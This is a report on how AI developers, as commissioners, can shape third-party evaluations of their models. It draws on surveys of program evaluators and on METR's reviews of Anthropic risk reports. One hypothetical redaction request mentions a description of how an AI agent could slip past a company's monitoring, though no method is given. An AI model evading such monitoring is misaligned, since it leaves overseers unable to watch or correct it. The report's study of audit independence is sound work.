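# Commissioner influence on third-party audits of frontier AI developers

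## Commissioners, evaluators and audits of AI developers

Developers of the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, now invite outside organisations to examine their models and safety practices. These organisations may test what a model can do, read internal documents, question staff, or assess the company's own argument that a model is safe enough to use. Customers, investors and governments rely on the results because they cannot see most of the evidence themselves. But the company being examined often chooses the examiner, supplies the evidence and reads the draft before publication, even though it has the most to lose from a critical report.

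In spring 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, published a critical review of an Anthropic risk assessment, although Anthropic could have vetoed publication. The assessment, part of a Risk Report issued in February, argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic gave METR a confidential supplement and saw a list of METR's disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of METR's own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of such automation. It called the evidence in the Risk Report itself "inadequate". The report had relied on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was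 whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and the most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", which covered anything below 50 per cent.

Anthropic held a veto but allowed the criticism to be published. Outsiders cannot tell from this one case how Anthropic would have treated a harsher verdict, such as a finding that the risk was high. The agreement did make a veto harder to hide, because METR could say publicly throughout that a review was under way.

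### Four roles around an evaluation

A commissioner is the party that orders an evaluation and sets its terms, whether or not it pays. The evaluator is the person or organisation that does the work and reports the findings. The other roles are paying for the evaluation, supplying the information and using the result. In public administration, different bodies often hold these roles. A ministry might order and pay for a study of a job-training scheme, while the agency that runs the scheme supplies the records and a parliamentary committee uses the report when it debates the next budget.

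An AI developer can hold all four roles at once. In the spring review, Anthropic held three. It agreed the terms, supplied the non-public evidence and prepared to revise its Risk Report in response, but it did not pay for the review. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, though developers give it access and free tokens (the units by which companies measure a model's use).

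METR itself designed the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies supplied models and internal information, and any of them could have withdrawn without public disclosure, but they had no right to approve the final publication. METR has also evaluated models from the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families without any company involvement.

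Commissioning an audit, paying for it and supplying its information are worth distinguishing because each gives a different kind of influence. Whoever commissions the audit can narrow its question, whoever pays can withhold the next contract, and whoever supplies the information can leave things out. Removing the payment leaves the other two kinds of influence in place.

### Evaluation, audit, and who carries them out

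People in the field use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter definitions. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used to train a model. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them. Assessment covers both. An audit is an assessment in which a qualified outside party with deep access to non-public information checks a developer's claims, systems and practices against stated standards. The paper is concerned with "frontier" developers, meaning those whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the state of the art.

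A third-party evaluation usually means any assessment of a developer's models or practices by an outside organisation. Third-party audits are a small subset of these evaluations. Brundage and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not yet exist, although they counted an earlier METR review of an Anthropic report among the first to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance. METR itself had said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Developers have a reason to prefer the word "audited", since readers will take it to mean much more than "tested".

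The evaluators themselves are a mixed group:

- METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a donation-funded nonprofit that, METR explains, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents.
- Apollo Research is a private research organisation, with its roots in London, that tests models mainly for deception and hidden pursuit of goals.
- Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a commercial security company that tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks.
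- The UK AI Security Institute is a research body inside the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department.

Larger commercial firms have begun to join them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture, a consultancy, would place evaluators inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. A month later, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named METR, Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio as evaluators and set out what an evaluator needs, including independence from the company, such as holding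 no equity in it. The conditions are sensible, but Anthropic, the company under evaluation, wrote them and also chose the evaluators.

### What program evaluation has to do with it

Program evaluation is the systematic study of whether a public program or policy works, how it works and for whom. Government departments, foundations and charities commission these studies in areas such as schools, health campaigns and aid projects. Evaluators have worried for decades about pressure from the people who hire them, and researchers have studied that pressure empirically since at least the early 1990s. This section draws on that research mainly because AI evaluation has nothing comparable yet.

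Schmidli, Pleger and Hadorn (2023) surveyed people who commission evaluations in the United States. Their paper, *Don't you forget about me*, also reviews this research and concludes that the commissioner is the main source of influence on evaluators. The commissioner can shape a study's scope, methods and resources, and sometimes individual results. The evaluator usually wants the next contract, and may also want continued access to research material and the prestige of official work. Schmidli and colleagues warn that a commissioner can end up in the position of a customer who is always right. Some writers distinguish "commissioner" from "client" for this reason, though Schmidli and colleagues use them as synonyms.

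Most of this applies to AI developers with little change. Brundage and colleagues describe developers granting non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. They say developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work. Evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access, and some also depend on developers for money.

A developer that commissions a study of its own product and conduct has more reason to fear a bad verdict than a government department that commissions a study of a policy. A department whose training scheme fails can close the scheme or point out that a previous minister designed it, but a developer whose newest model gets a bad verdict may have to delay the product that brings in its revenue. This difference in motive is one of degree, since departments also care about bad publicity. The difference in access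 is sharper, because a researcher can usually find participants in a public training scheme without the department's help, but nobody outside the developer can examine an unreleased model without its permission.

Both points suggest that AI evaluators could face stronger pressure than program evaluators do. But developers seek outside evaluation partly because they want customers and governments to believe them, and an evaluator known to yield to pressure is of little use for that. It is hard to say in advance which effect is stronger, and the answer probably depends on how unfavorable the findings are.

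### Good influence and bad

Commissioners who comment on a draft influence the evaluation and often improve it. *How to Manage Pressure to Change Reports* (2019), in the *American Journal of Evaluation*, says that nobody may ask evaluators to misrepresent their findings, but that evaluators are not above criticism. A blanket rule against influence would therefore block useful corrections as well as harmful demands.

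Pleger and Sager (2018), in *Betterment, undermining, support and distortion*, built a model to separate the two. It classifies influence by direction, meaning whether it improves an evaluation (constructive) or damages it (destructive), and by explicitness, meaning whether the commissioner exerts it directly or indirectly. The combinations give four types, whose initials form the model's name, BUSD. The examples below follow the survey questions that Schmidli and colleagues developed from these types.

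| | Constructive | Destructive |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Betterment: the commissioner points out what the evaluator could improve, without distorting results | Distortion: the commissioner demands that the evaluator cut certain results short |
| Implicit | Support: the commissioner is generally committed to a good evaluation, for example by handing over information early | Undermining: the commissioner's proposed amendments delay the evaluation |

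Pleger and Sager offer three questions for deciding whether an act of influence is constructive or destructive. As Schmidli and colleagues explain them, the questions are whether the party knows it is exerting influence (awareness), whether the consequences would lower the quality of the evaluation (intention), and whether the consequences would violate scientific standards (accordance). The influence is constructive if all three answers are no, and more destructive the more answers are yes, with accordance counting most.

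Taken literally, the scoring oddly denies three noes to a developer who knowingly sends in an accurate correction, because that developer gets a yes on awareness. The awareness question is better read as distinguishing a deliberate act from an accident. The second question's name is slightly misleading, since the question concerns consequences, and an evaluator seldom knows what a company intended anyway. In practice, the assessment depends mostly on accordance, the question an evaluator can answer from its own data and methods.

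### Three requests about a draft

Suppose an evaluator sends its draft to the developer, and three comments come back.

In the first case, the developer asks the evaluator to correct the model version, because the draft names the wrong one. This is betterment, because the developer acts knowingly, the change makes the report more accurate, and it breaches no standard. The evaluator can confirm the correction from its own test logs. Reviewing a draft for errors of this kind, with no power over the conclusions, is a factual check. The evaluator should still be careful if the developer goes on to argue that the findings do not apply to the version it released, because that inference is the evaluator's to make. Feedback can also properly go beyond typing errors. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed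 that comments from Anthropic had led METR to clarify some wording and improve its methodology, without changing any conclusions.

The second comment is a request that the evaluator remove a security detail, such as a description of how an AI agent could slip past the company's monitoring. The test questions give a less clear result here. The finding stays correct without the detail, and publishing it could help an attacker, but removing it makes the finding harder for readers to check. Pleger and Sager's two directions don't obviously cover a change that keeps a finding correct but leaves readers less informed. Whether the change is acceptable then depends largely on whether the evaluator may disclose that a detail was removed and say whether its conclusions rest on that detail.

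A large-scale example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. That reason mixes public safety with commercial advantage, and an outsider cannot separate the two. But METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Those disclosures make the redactions defensible, although readers still lose useful evidence. A request to hide that evidence was missing would be destructive whatever the motive, because readers would then misjudge how much of the supporting evidence they had seen.

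The third comment is a request to change "inadequate" to "could be improved". If the evaluator still thinks the evidence is inadequate, this is distortion. It is also a clear case of misrepresentation pressure, an attempt to make an evaluator report findings in a way that the evaluator thinks the evidence does not support. "Could be improved" is true of almost any document, and a developer can easily defend the change as a matter of tone, but readers would no longer learn that the evidence does not support the conclusion. In the survey by Schmidli and colleagues, requests to rephrase evaluative sentences were the most common kind of potentially destructive influence that the American commissioners admitted to. Schmidli and colleagues counted such requests as destructive but acknowledged that some of them, like a request for a more positive presentation, may serve to remove a factual error.

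Readers can judge a change of adjective in a review by checking what else changed. METR dropped two objections from an updated version of its spring review but kept the word "inadequate". One objection was that Anthropic's Risk Report said no survey participant thought the model met the threshold, although one respondent had never directly answered the key question. The other was that a description of the improvements the survey asked about omitted the word "modest". METR dropped both because it expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report. It published the original review alongside the updated one and explained the differences in an appendix.

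All three comments are explicit, so an evaluator can keep a record of them. Implicit influence is harder to detect. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR disclosed that its need for strong working relationships with companies had affected the design of the exercise, including the option to leave silently, and smaller judgement calls such as how readily it contested redactions. In some cases METR held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim is often good editing. But companies could have had this influence without asking for it or even knowing about it. On Pleger and Sager's first question, that ignorance would count in the companies' favour, though the effect on the published report is the same whether or not they knew.

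## How often commissioners press evaluators to change findings

Most of the evidence on how often commissioners ask for such changes comes from surveys. In *Program Evaluators and Ethical Challenges*, Morris and Cohn (1993) asked a random sample of American Evaluation Association members about ethical problems in their work. Respondents described problems with the reporting of findings far more often than any others. Later researchers asked specifically about pressure, first surveying evaluators in four countries and then commissioners in two. Evaluators and commissioners give very different accounts, and all the surveys have faults, but a few findings are solid enough to use.

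### Evaluators in the United States

The largest of the surveys, Morris and Clark's *You Want Me to Do WHAT?* (2013), asked members of the American Evaluation Association about pressure from key stakeholders to misrepresent findings. A key stakeholder was someone with an important interest in the evaluation, such as the commissioner. The anonymous questionnaire went to a random sample of more than 2,500 members, and 37 per cent responded. Morris (2009), a conference paper with the same title, gives the number of respondents as 940.

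Forty-two per cent of the respondents, or about 395 people, had faced this pressure. Of these, 70 per cent had faced it more than once, or about 29 per cent of all respondents. The stakeholder usually wanted the results to look better than the evaluator thought the evidence warranted. In nearly 40 per cent of the episodes, the evaluator believed the stakeholder knew this was misrepresentation. In the rest, the evaluator thought otherwise or was not sure, so much of the pressure may come from people who sincerely think the evaluator is being too harsh.

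Evaluators reported that the pressure led to misrepresentation in only 16 per cent of episodes. Morris and Clark took this and their other results as a sign that evaluators handle most incidents reasonably well, if not ideally. Respondents were least satisfied ethically when someone changed a report without their consent.

The 42 per cent figure is the share of people who had ever experienced pressure, and the 16 per cent figure is a share of episodes. Neither is adjusted for the number of reports those people wrote, so multiplying them (0.42 × 0.16 = 0.067) does not show that pressure distorts about 7 per cent of evaluation reports.

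The share of reports that contain a misrepresentation cannot be calculated from the published figures, which fit all three of the following cases equally well. Of 100 evaluators, 42 would have faced pressure, 13 of them once. If the other 29 faced it three times each, there would be 100 episodes, 16 per cent of which would result in a misrepresentation. If each of the 100 evaluators has written ten reports, and no report involves more than one episode, 1.6 per cent of reports contain a misrepresentation. If each has written 40 reports, the share falls to 0.4 per cent. If each has written ten and the 29 faced pressure over every one, it rises to nearly 5 per cent.

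Estimating the share of reports that commissioners press evaluators to change would also require a sample of reports, or at least of studies. In *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) sampled published public health trials and asked their lead authors whether funders had tried to suppress findings. The sample could not include trials that funders had kept out of print altogether.

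### Evaluators in Switzerland and Germany

Pleger and Sager (2016), in *Don't tell me cause it hurts*, found similar results among members of the Swiss Evaluation Society. About half had faced pressure, most commonly from the person who had hired them, and 90 per cent of that half had faced it more than once. Their companion article, *Die Beeinflussung in der Evaluationstätigkeit in der Schweiz* (2016), reports that they approached 473 members in spring 2014, that a third replied, and that 61 of 123 evaluators had faced pressure.

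Roughly 30 per cent of the Swiss evaluators surveyed appear to have received a request to distort the content of their results. The reported figure is 60 per cent, but the questionnaire ended for anyone who reported no pressure, so that figure must cover only the half who had faced some.

Pressure was more frequent in summative evaluations, which judge how well a program has worked, than in formative ones, which help the people running a program improve it. The difference makes sense because a summative verdict can decide whether a program survives. An outside assessment of whether a finished AI model is safe enough to release is summative, while tests that help a developer's engineers fix a model during training are formative. If the Swiss pattern holds for AI audits, the assessments that the public relies on are more exposed to pressure.

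Swiss evaluators also wrote comments, many of them about pressure that a yes-or-no question would easily miss. Commissioners seldom made outright demands and more often expressed wishes. They spent a long time adjusting questionnaires and drafts, caused delays, or mentioned how other evaluators would have done the work. Some dictated or ruled out particular interviewees. One respondent thought that economic dependence on commissioners could influence an evaluator more than the commissioner did. A survey about requests will not detect this influence when an evaluator softens a draft in advance, because the commissioner then has no reason to request changes.

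Another Swiss respondent said that the federal government's standard contract terms allowed commissioners to prevent publication, which made them less tempted to influence the results. If that is right, a low rate of pressure could simply mean that commissioners are able to block reports instead. The absence of reported pressure on an AI evaluator would likewise mean little if the developer could have vetoed the report, as in METR's spring review.

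Pleger and Sager also asked whether the person applying the pressure had known that the request meant presenting results wrongly or inaccurately. A fifth of the evaluators said yes, 9 per cent said no, about a third did not know, and 43 per cent had met both kinds of situation. Pleger and Sager infer that nobody intended the influence in about half of the cases. The answers do not support so strong a conclusion, because the 43 per cent had also met people who knew what they were asking for.

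*Unabhängigkeit von Evaluationen* (Stockmann, Meyer and Schenke, 2011) reports an online survey of evaluators in Germany and concludes that influence was frequent and usually subtle, and that it often changed what the evaluator did. Evaluators rated how often they had experienced specific requests from commissioners, on a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (very often). *Evaluation zwischen Angebot und Nachfrage* (Emrich, 2014) reprints the answers, which came from 165 to 170 evaluators depending on the question. In the table below, "often" combines the top two points of the scale.

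| What the commissioner asked for | At least once | Often |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase individual sentences | 88% | 37% |
| Present the results more positively | 75% | 22% |
| Use a different method | 72% | 16% |
| Draw different conclusions from the results | 63% | 16% |
| Distort the content | 55% | 9% |
| Use different data sources | 54% | 7% |
| Present the results more negatively | 26% | 2% |

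Asking an evaluator to reword a sentence is often legitimate, so the 88 per cent figure is weak evidence of distortion. The 55 per cent figure is much stronger evidence, because these evaluators themselves classed the request as one to distort content. Requests for a more positive picture were far more common than requests for a more negative one. Similarly, evaluators in the Swiss survey were most often asked to rephrase evaluative sentences and least often asked to present a more negative picture.

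The German conclusion that influence often succeeds is compatible with the American finding that pressure led to misrepresentation in only 16 per cent of episodes. Stockmann and colleagues were referring to any change in the evaluator's behaviour, and an evaluator can reword a sentence or add a data source at a commissioner's request without misrepresenting anything.

### Comparing the countries

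*Are some countries more prone to pressure evaluators than others?* (Pleger, Sager and colleagues, 2017) compares these three surveys with a British one, *Evaluation under contract*, of academics who had done commissioned research for government. In all four countries, the main source of pressure was the person who had commissioned the work. Pressure seemed more likely in Germany than in the other countries, but German evaluators were no more inclined to give in. Pleger and colleagues suggest that a strong state tradition in Germany encourages the pressure and that evaluators' professional principles help them resist it.

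The country ranking is much less secure than the finding about commissioners. The researchers asked different questions of different groups, and even the published percentages are hard to compare. Social Science Space's *Prone to Pressure* (2016), a summary that Pleger and Sager wrote for a general audience, reports that 70 per cent of American, 49 per cent of German and 90 per cent of Swiss evaluators had faced pressure repeatedly. However, the American and Swiss figures are shares of the evaluators who had faced any pressure, while the German figure appears to be a share of everyone who answered. As shares of everyone who answered, the American figure is about 29 per cent and the Swiss about 45 per cent, which moves Germany from last to first, just ahead of Switzerland.

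### What commissioners admit

Until 2018, almost all of this research relied on evaluators' own accounts. Pleger and Hadorn (2018) then surveyed commissioners in Switzerland for *The big bad wolf's view*. Schmidli and colleagues, who compared the Swiss answers with their own American ones, report that 36 of the 39 Swiss commissioners said no evaluator had ever accused them of pressing for incorrect or inaccurate results. Two did not know, and one said an evaluator had.

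The American survey took place in April and May 2019. Schmidli and colleagues collected 55,683 email addresses of people who might have commissioned an evaluation, and also wrote to 1,000 AEA members. They got 62 usable cases. Respondents could skip questions, so many results are based on answers from fewer than 30 people.

Of the 26 commissioners with a score for destructive influence, 84 per cent had exercised it at least once. Most of these fell into the "once" category, and none into "many times". The individual answers are more informative than the total:

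- 17 of 27 had asked an evaluator to rephrase evaluative sentences.
- 10 of 26 had referred to how others would have approached the work.
- 8 of 27 had asked for the omission of certain parts.
- 7 of 27, or 26 per cent, had asked for a more positive presentation of the results.
- 7 of 27 had told evaluators what results they expected. (The text of the paper mentions only one person here, but its table shows seven.)
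- 7 of 27 had renegotiated fees.
- 1 of 27 had withheld important information.

Schmidli and colleagues also asked what commissioners had done when an evaluation left them dissatisfied. Of the 18 who answered, ten had never imposed any consequences on the evaluator. Four had signalled that they would not consider the evaluator for future work, and three had said that they could withdraw the contract. Three had offered clear incentives to change the results, in one case by threatening not to publish the report. Two had asked for different results while implying that a refusal would have bad consequences.

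A commissioner who gets a late or incompetent report has every right not to rehire the evaluator. Of 21 commissioners who gave reasons for their dissatisfaction, 81 per cent named poor quality. Other complaints were about the findings. One commissioner had wanted more emphasis on the project's strengths and successes. Another complained that the evaluator had toned down in writing what the commissioner had heard in the oral briefing.

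Dissatisfied commissioners were more likely to have used destructive influence (p = 0.021). Schmidli and colleagues conclude that reducing dissatisfaction, for instance through better dialogue early in the evaluation, would reduce this influence. That may well help when the dissatisfaction comes from a misunderstanding or poor work. But an unwelcome finding could cause both the dissatisfaction and the pressure, and then early dialogue would help only if it prepared the commissioner for bad news.

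Commissioners did not usually get everything they asked for. Of 30 American respondents, 21 said that requests for amendments generally ended in a compromise, eight said that evaluators generally did not make the changes, and one said that they generally did. Schmidli and colleagues find it ethically reassuring that evaluators rarely accepted requests in full. Compromising on a fact or a badly worded sentence may be harmless, but compromising on a verdict is more worrying. If an evaluator believes something is "inadequate" and the commissioner prefers "could be improved", any wording in between is weaker than what the evaluator believes.

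### Why the two sides disagree

None of the 32 American commissioners who answered the question recalled an evaluator accusing them of pressing for incorrect or inaccurate results, although two were unsure. Yet 42 per cent of American evaluators had faced such pressure. Schmidli and colleagues think the two results differ partly because evaluators seldom complain directly to commissioners. Evaluators fear losing the next contract, and American evaluators appear less hopeful than Swiss ones that pressure can be prevented. The researchers also think commissioners remember their own conduct too favourably.

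Commissioners and evaluators may also disagree about what an evaluator's job is. Emrich reprints a question that asked German evaluators how far they agreed that evaluators should align results with the commissioner's interests. Their average was only 2.0 on a six-point scale. Schmidli and colleagues report averages of 2.9 for American commissioners and 3.6 for Swiss ones on a similar statement about adjusting results to the commissioner's expectations and needs. The comparison is rough because the wording and the countries differ. Still, a commissioner who thinks results normally fit the client's needs will not see asking for that as pressure.

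A lack of complaints from evaluators is therefore poor evidence that a commissioner has behaved well. An AI developer could have interfered a great deal without any evaluator ever accusing it.

### How far to trust the answers

Sixty-three per cent of the people in Morris and Clark's sample did not reply. Evaluators who had faced pressure had more reason to reply, which would make the 42 per cent too high, but those who gave in had a reason not to, which would make the 16 per cent figure for giving in too low. If none of the non-respondents had ever faced pressure, the share of the whole sample who had would be about 16 per cent (0.42 × 0.37). If all of them had, it would be about 79 per cent. The matching minimum for Switzerland is 13 per cent, or 61 of the 473 members, some of whom were commissioners and should not count. The range is very wide, but even at the minimums roughly one evaluator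 in six or eight had faced pressure.

Those minimums assume that evaluators recognise pressure correctly. Nobody compared the disputed drafts with the data behind them, and an evaluator who has made a mistake can experience a valid correction as pressure. One Swiss respondent called the concept imprecise, since interpreting results always involves discretion and the commissioner may know the context better. Evaluators can also fail to recognise pressure, because someone the commissioner has persuaded will remember the change as an improvement. Emrich suggests indirect questioning as a more reliable way to find out how many evaluators have given in. In one such technique, a coin toss decides whether each person answers truthfully or gives a fixed answer, so no single reply is incriminating but the researcher can still estimate the overall rate.

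The figure of 84 per cent for destructive influence is the weakest of all. Schmidli and colleagues' scale counts renegotiating a fee and any request to rephrase an evaluative sentence, so a commissioner who once asked an evaluator to repair a misleading sentence can land in the same group as one who demanded a false conclusion. The scale's items are also not very consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, which runs up to 1 and measures how consistently a set of questions tracks one underlying thing, was 0.635 even after the researchers dropped an item, against 0.842 for the scale of constructive influence. Schmidli and colleagues acknowledge that they may slightly overestimate some forms of destructive influence. The overestimate in the combined figure is probably more than slight, given that 17 commissioners had asked for rephrasing and only seven for a more positive presentation.

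The questions with a clearer meaning had too few respondents for precise estimates. Seven out of 27 is 26 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 13 to 45 per cent. For the four out of 18 who had put future work at risk, it runs from about 9 to 45 per cent. Both intervals also assume a random sample, which this was not. More than 56,000 emails produced 62 usable cases, though the true response rate is unknown because most recipients may never have commissioned an evaluation.

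Some findings are still credible because they do not depend much on who chose to answer. The same German evaluators who reported many requests for a more positive picture reported few for a more negative one, and self-selection alone seems unlikely to produce so large a difference. Surveys in four countries, run by different research teams with different groups of respondents, found that the commissioner was the main source of pressure, although the Swiss survey borrowed from the earlier questionnaires. Commissioners' admissions also deserve some weight, since people seldom invent misconduct of their own. Seven commissioners said they had asked for more positive results, and four said they had put future work at risk. These admissions cannot establish how common such pressure is, but they do establish that it happens. Both surveys of commissioners also found that evaluators almost never confront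 them about pressure.

None of the surveys can be used to estimate what share of reports were distorted, and the 42 per cent figure should not be used as an estimate for AI evaluators.

### Newer evidence, and AI evaluators

The evidence is also getting old. The American survey of evaluators dates from 2009 or earlier, the German one from 2011 or earlier, the Swiss one from 2014, and the survey of American commissioners from 2019. Little has appeared since 2023. In a post for the Australian Evaluation Society that draws on a 2024 conference, Main, Williams and colleagues count attempts by commissioners to manipulate an evaluation's process or results among the most serious difficulties that evaluators appear to have. Some evaluators they describe negotiated over the outcome, while others built trust with stakeholders or took the problem to someone more senior. People who attend a conference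 are not a random sample of evaluators, so the post is better evidence that the problem persists than of how common it is.

There is no known survey of AI evaluators about pressure from developers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that developers and evaluators may disagree about which findings belong in a public summary, and that such disagreements could delay publication or remove relevant context. The paper identifies where pressure could arise but does not measure how often it does. METR's disclosure about its working relationships with companies is more direct evidence, but it comes from only one evaluator, which chose to be open about those relationships.

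An anonymous survey of frontier AI evaluators would be hard to run because the field is so small. The AEA has thousands of members who work for many different commissioners, so an evaluator can describe an incident without identifying anyone. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and few people outside them negotiate over drafts of their evaluations. Readers could often tell which company, and perhaps which person, an answer described, so evaluators who depend on those companies for access would have good reason not to reply.

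The field's small size does make another method practical. For every evaluation, evaluators could record each change to a finding that the developer requested, whether they made it, and why. METR has already disclosed some of this in its reviews of Anthropic's reports. If every evaluator kept such a record, including for unpublished evaluations, researchers could calculate the share of evaluations whose findings developers had tried to change. No survey of program evaluators has produced an equivalent figure.

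## Choosing the evaluator and setting the question

The commissioner has usually chosen the evaluator and agreed the terms of reference (the questions, methods, timetable and limits of the evaluation) before there are any findings to dispute. Most of the surveys described above asked about later pressure on the findings themselves. A British study compared the stages of commissioned research and found a clear association between government involvement and more favourable reports at only one stage, the setting of the research questions.

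### Three stages of commissioned research

*Evaluation under contract*, by the LSE GV314 Group, examines whether British government departments pressure the academics who evaluate their policies, and whether the academics give in. The group was made up of staff and students from an undergraduate course at the London School of Economics. In autumn 2011 it collected the 215 reports of government-commissioned research since 2005 that it could find online. It then emailed the academics who had written them, along with others whose university web pages mentioned similar work. Of 357 people, 204 (57 per cent) returned a questionnaire, and half of those added written comments. The group also interviewed 22 researchers. It left out commercial researchers because none had replied to its early approaches.

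Officials have good reasons to supervise research they pay for, and a survey of researchers cannot show what the officials intended. The group therefore looked at what departments did while designing the research, managing it and commenting on the draft. It compared these actions with whether respondents described their final report as supportive of the policy. If pressure at some stage worked, researchers who experienced it at that stage should have written more supportive reports.

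| Stage | What the researcher reported | Supportive reports |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Researchers set the questions (43 reports) | 23% |
| Design | Government set the questions (80) | 50% |
| Design | Both set them together (44) | 57% |
| Management | About the right amount of contact with officials | 48% |
| Management | Too much contact | 40% |
| Drafting | No request for substantial changes (80) | 46% |
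| Drafting | Request, and a compromise (58) | 52% |
| Drafting | Request, and the researcher made the changes (13) | 15% |
| Drafting | Request, and the researcher refused (4) | 50% |

Fifty-two per cent of reports were supportive when government set the questions, alone or jointly, compared with 23 per cent when the researchers set them alone. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but its size is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 14 to 45 percentage points.

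The figure was no lower when a researcher helped draft the questions. The difference between 50 and 57 per cent could easily be chance, but if the only problem were that officials dictated the questions, joint drafting should have lowered the figure. An AI developer's statement that it designed an evaluation with an outside organisation is therefore weak reassurance.

Respondents described how this early influence worked. One called the choice of topics and the detailed specification "the real place where research is politically managed". Another had worked on an experiment where the department would not allow a realistic control group, and thought the resulting answer was not worth having. On a different project, civil servants replaced the whole sample of case studies, making it more likely to include people sympathetic to the policy. One department more or less told an interviewee at the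 outset that the report was meant to show that the program was cost-effective.

Departments also pressed for changes to drafts. Fifty-two per cent of respondents had received requests for substantial changes, defined in the questionnaire as changes affecting how readers would interpret the findings or how much weight they would give them. Of the 89 who received such requests, 74 per cent compromised, 20 per cent made the changes as requested and 5 per cent made none. Yet the requests had no visible effect on the overall verdicts. Across all three groups, 45 per cent of the reports that departments had tried to change were supportive, compared with 46 per cent of the rest.

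Edward Page, the professor who led the project, wrote in a summary for general readers that government pressure had no impact at any stage after design, but the data do not support so firm a statement. Samples of this size cannot rule out an effect of about 15 percentage points in either direction. Departments also presumably ask for the most changes when a draft is most critical, and a harsh draft may still count as unsupportive after its author has softened it. That could be why the 13 researchers who simply gave in had the fewest supportive reports. The measure is also coarse, because changing "inadequate" to "could be improved" would rarely turn an unsupportive report into a supportive one.

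Even so, influence could plausibly work better at the start. Researchers generally told the LSE group that they gave way on wording only when the data allowed it. They could not apply that test at the design stage, because there were no data yet. If officials rule out a comparison group, the researcher has no result to defend, and nobody finds out what the comparison would have shown. The group credits academic careers and the government's own research managers with helping researchers to resist, but both probably help more in an argument over results than in one over which results to collect.

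### Why the link may not be causal

Departments did not choose at random which researchers could set their own questions. A department may write precise questions for a program that it understands well and that is working, and let researchers set the questions when a program is new or in trouble. In that case, the favourable reports on the department's questions would be accurate. The LSE group itself rejects the assumption that a supportive report must be compromised.

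Political commitment could produce the same pattern. In *Policy experiments*, Ettelt and colleagues examined three high-profile pilots in English health and social care and concluded that randomised trials were expected to confirm the direction of policy. A department committed to a policy may specify the evaluation tightly and also put more money and effort into making the policy succeed.

The survey could not separate these explanations. The group did not compare departments or topics, to protect respondents' anonymity, though one respondent reported very good experiences with one department and said they would not have touched another "with a bargepole". The academics also reported both of the correlated measures themselves, and someone who has written a critical report may remember having had more say over the questions. The group acknowledges that academics have an interest in appearing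 independent whether or not they are.

A better test would give the same program to two teams, one with the department's questions and one free to write its own. This is hard with a job-training scheme, which changes while researchers study it. It would be much easier with an AI model, because two evaluators can test identical copies in the same week. Until someone runs such a test, the LSE result justifies examining terms of reference closely, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how much they bias a verdict.

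### Budgets, timetables and missing comparisons

A commissioner can determine much of what an evaluation finds without writing its question. In *Making the most of evaluation*, Salisbury, Stewart and colleagues (2011) studied how the English health service evaluated the initiatives in a 2006 government white paper, examining 21 evaluations in depth and interviewing 60 people. Most of the evaluations collected evidence about uptake, how the service ran and what users thought of it, but few produced robust evidence of benefits or costs. Departments often commissioned evaluations too late to influence decisions about implementation.

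The LSE group draws on the same research to explain how this can favour the commissioner. Budgets, timelines and prescribed methods often prevented a clear judgement on whether a policy worked. The specification would call for comments from service providers and general measures of satisfaction, which tend to give a more flattering picture than a comparison with a control group. Some initiatives had started before their evaluation began, so researchers could no longer record conditions without them. In other cases the pilot sites were so unusual that researchers could hardly find comparable places.

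These problems can arise even when the commissioner doesn't want a flattering report. Salisbury and colleagues found that the commissioners of these evaluations had similar concerns to the evaluators. In *How does the commissioning process hinder the uptake of complexity-appropriate evaluation?*, Cox and Barbrook-Johnson (2021) interviewed nine British commissioners and ten contractors, who said that competitive tendering left too little time and flexibility for methods suited to complicated policies, and that the people scoring bids struggled to compare different methods fairly. In the LSE survey, 47 per cent of respondents agreed that keeping costs down played too large a role in deciding what research government wanted, and 23 per cent disagreed.

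Governments can also set a roll-out date before they have the evidence. PIRU's *Policy process for implementing individual budgets highlights some of the tensions* (2015) describes a plan to give people budgets for their own social care. In January 2005 the Cabinet Office described a national roll-out by 2012, subject to evaluation and available resources. By March the Department for Work and Pensions was promising it by 2010. Officials still accepted in principle that the scheme might fail, but once a launch date is public, an evaluator who finds against the scheme is asking ministers to break a promise.

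### Who makes these decisions in AI

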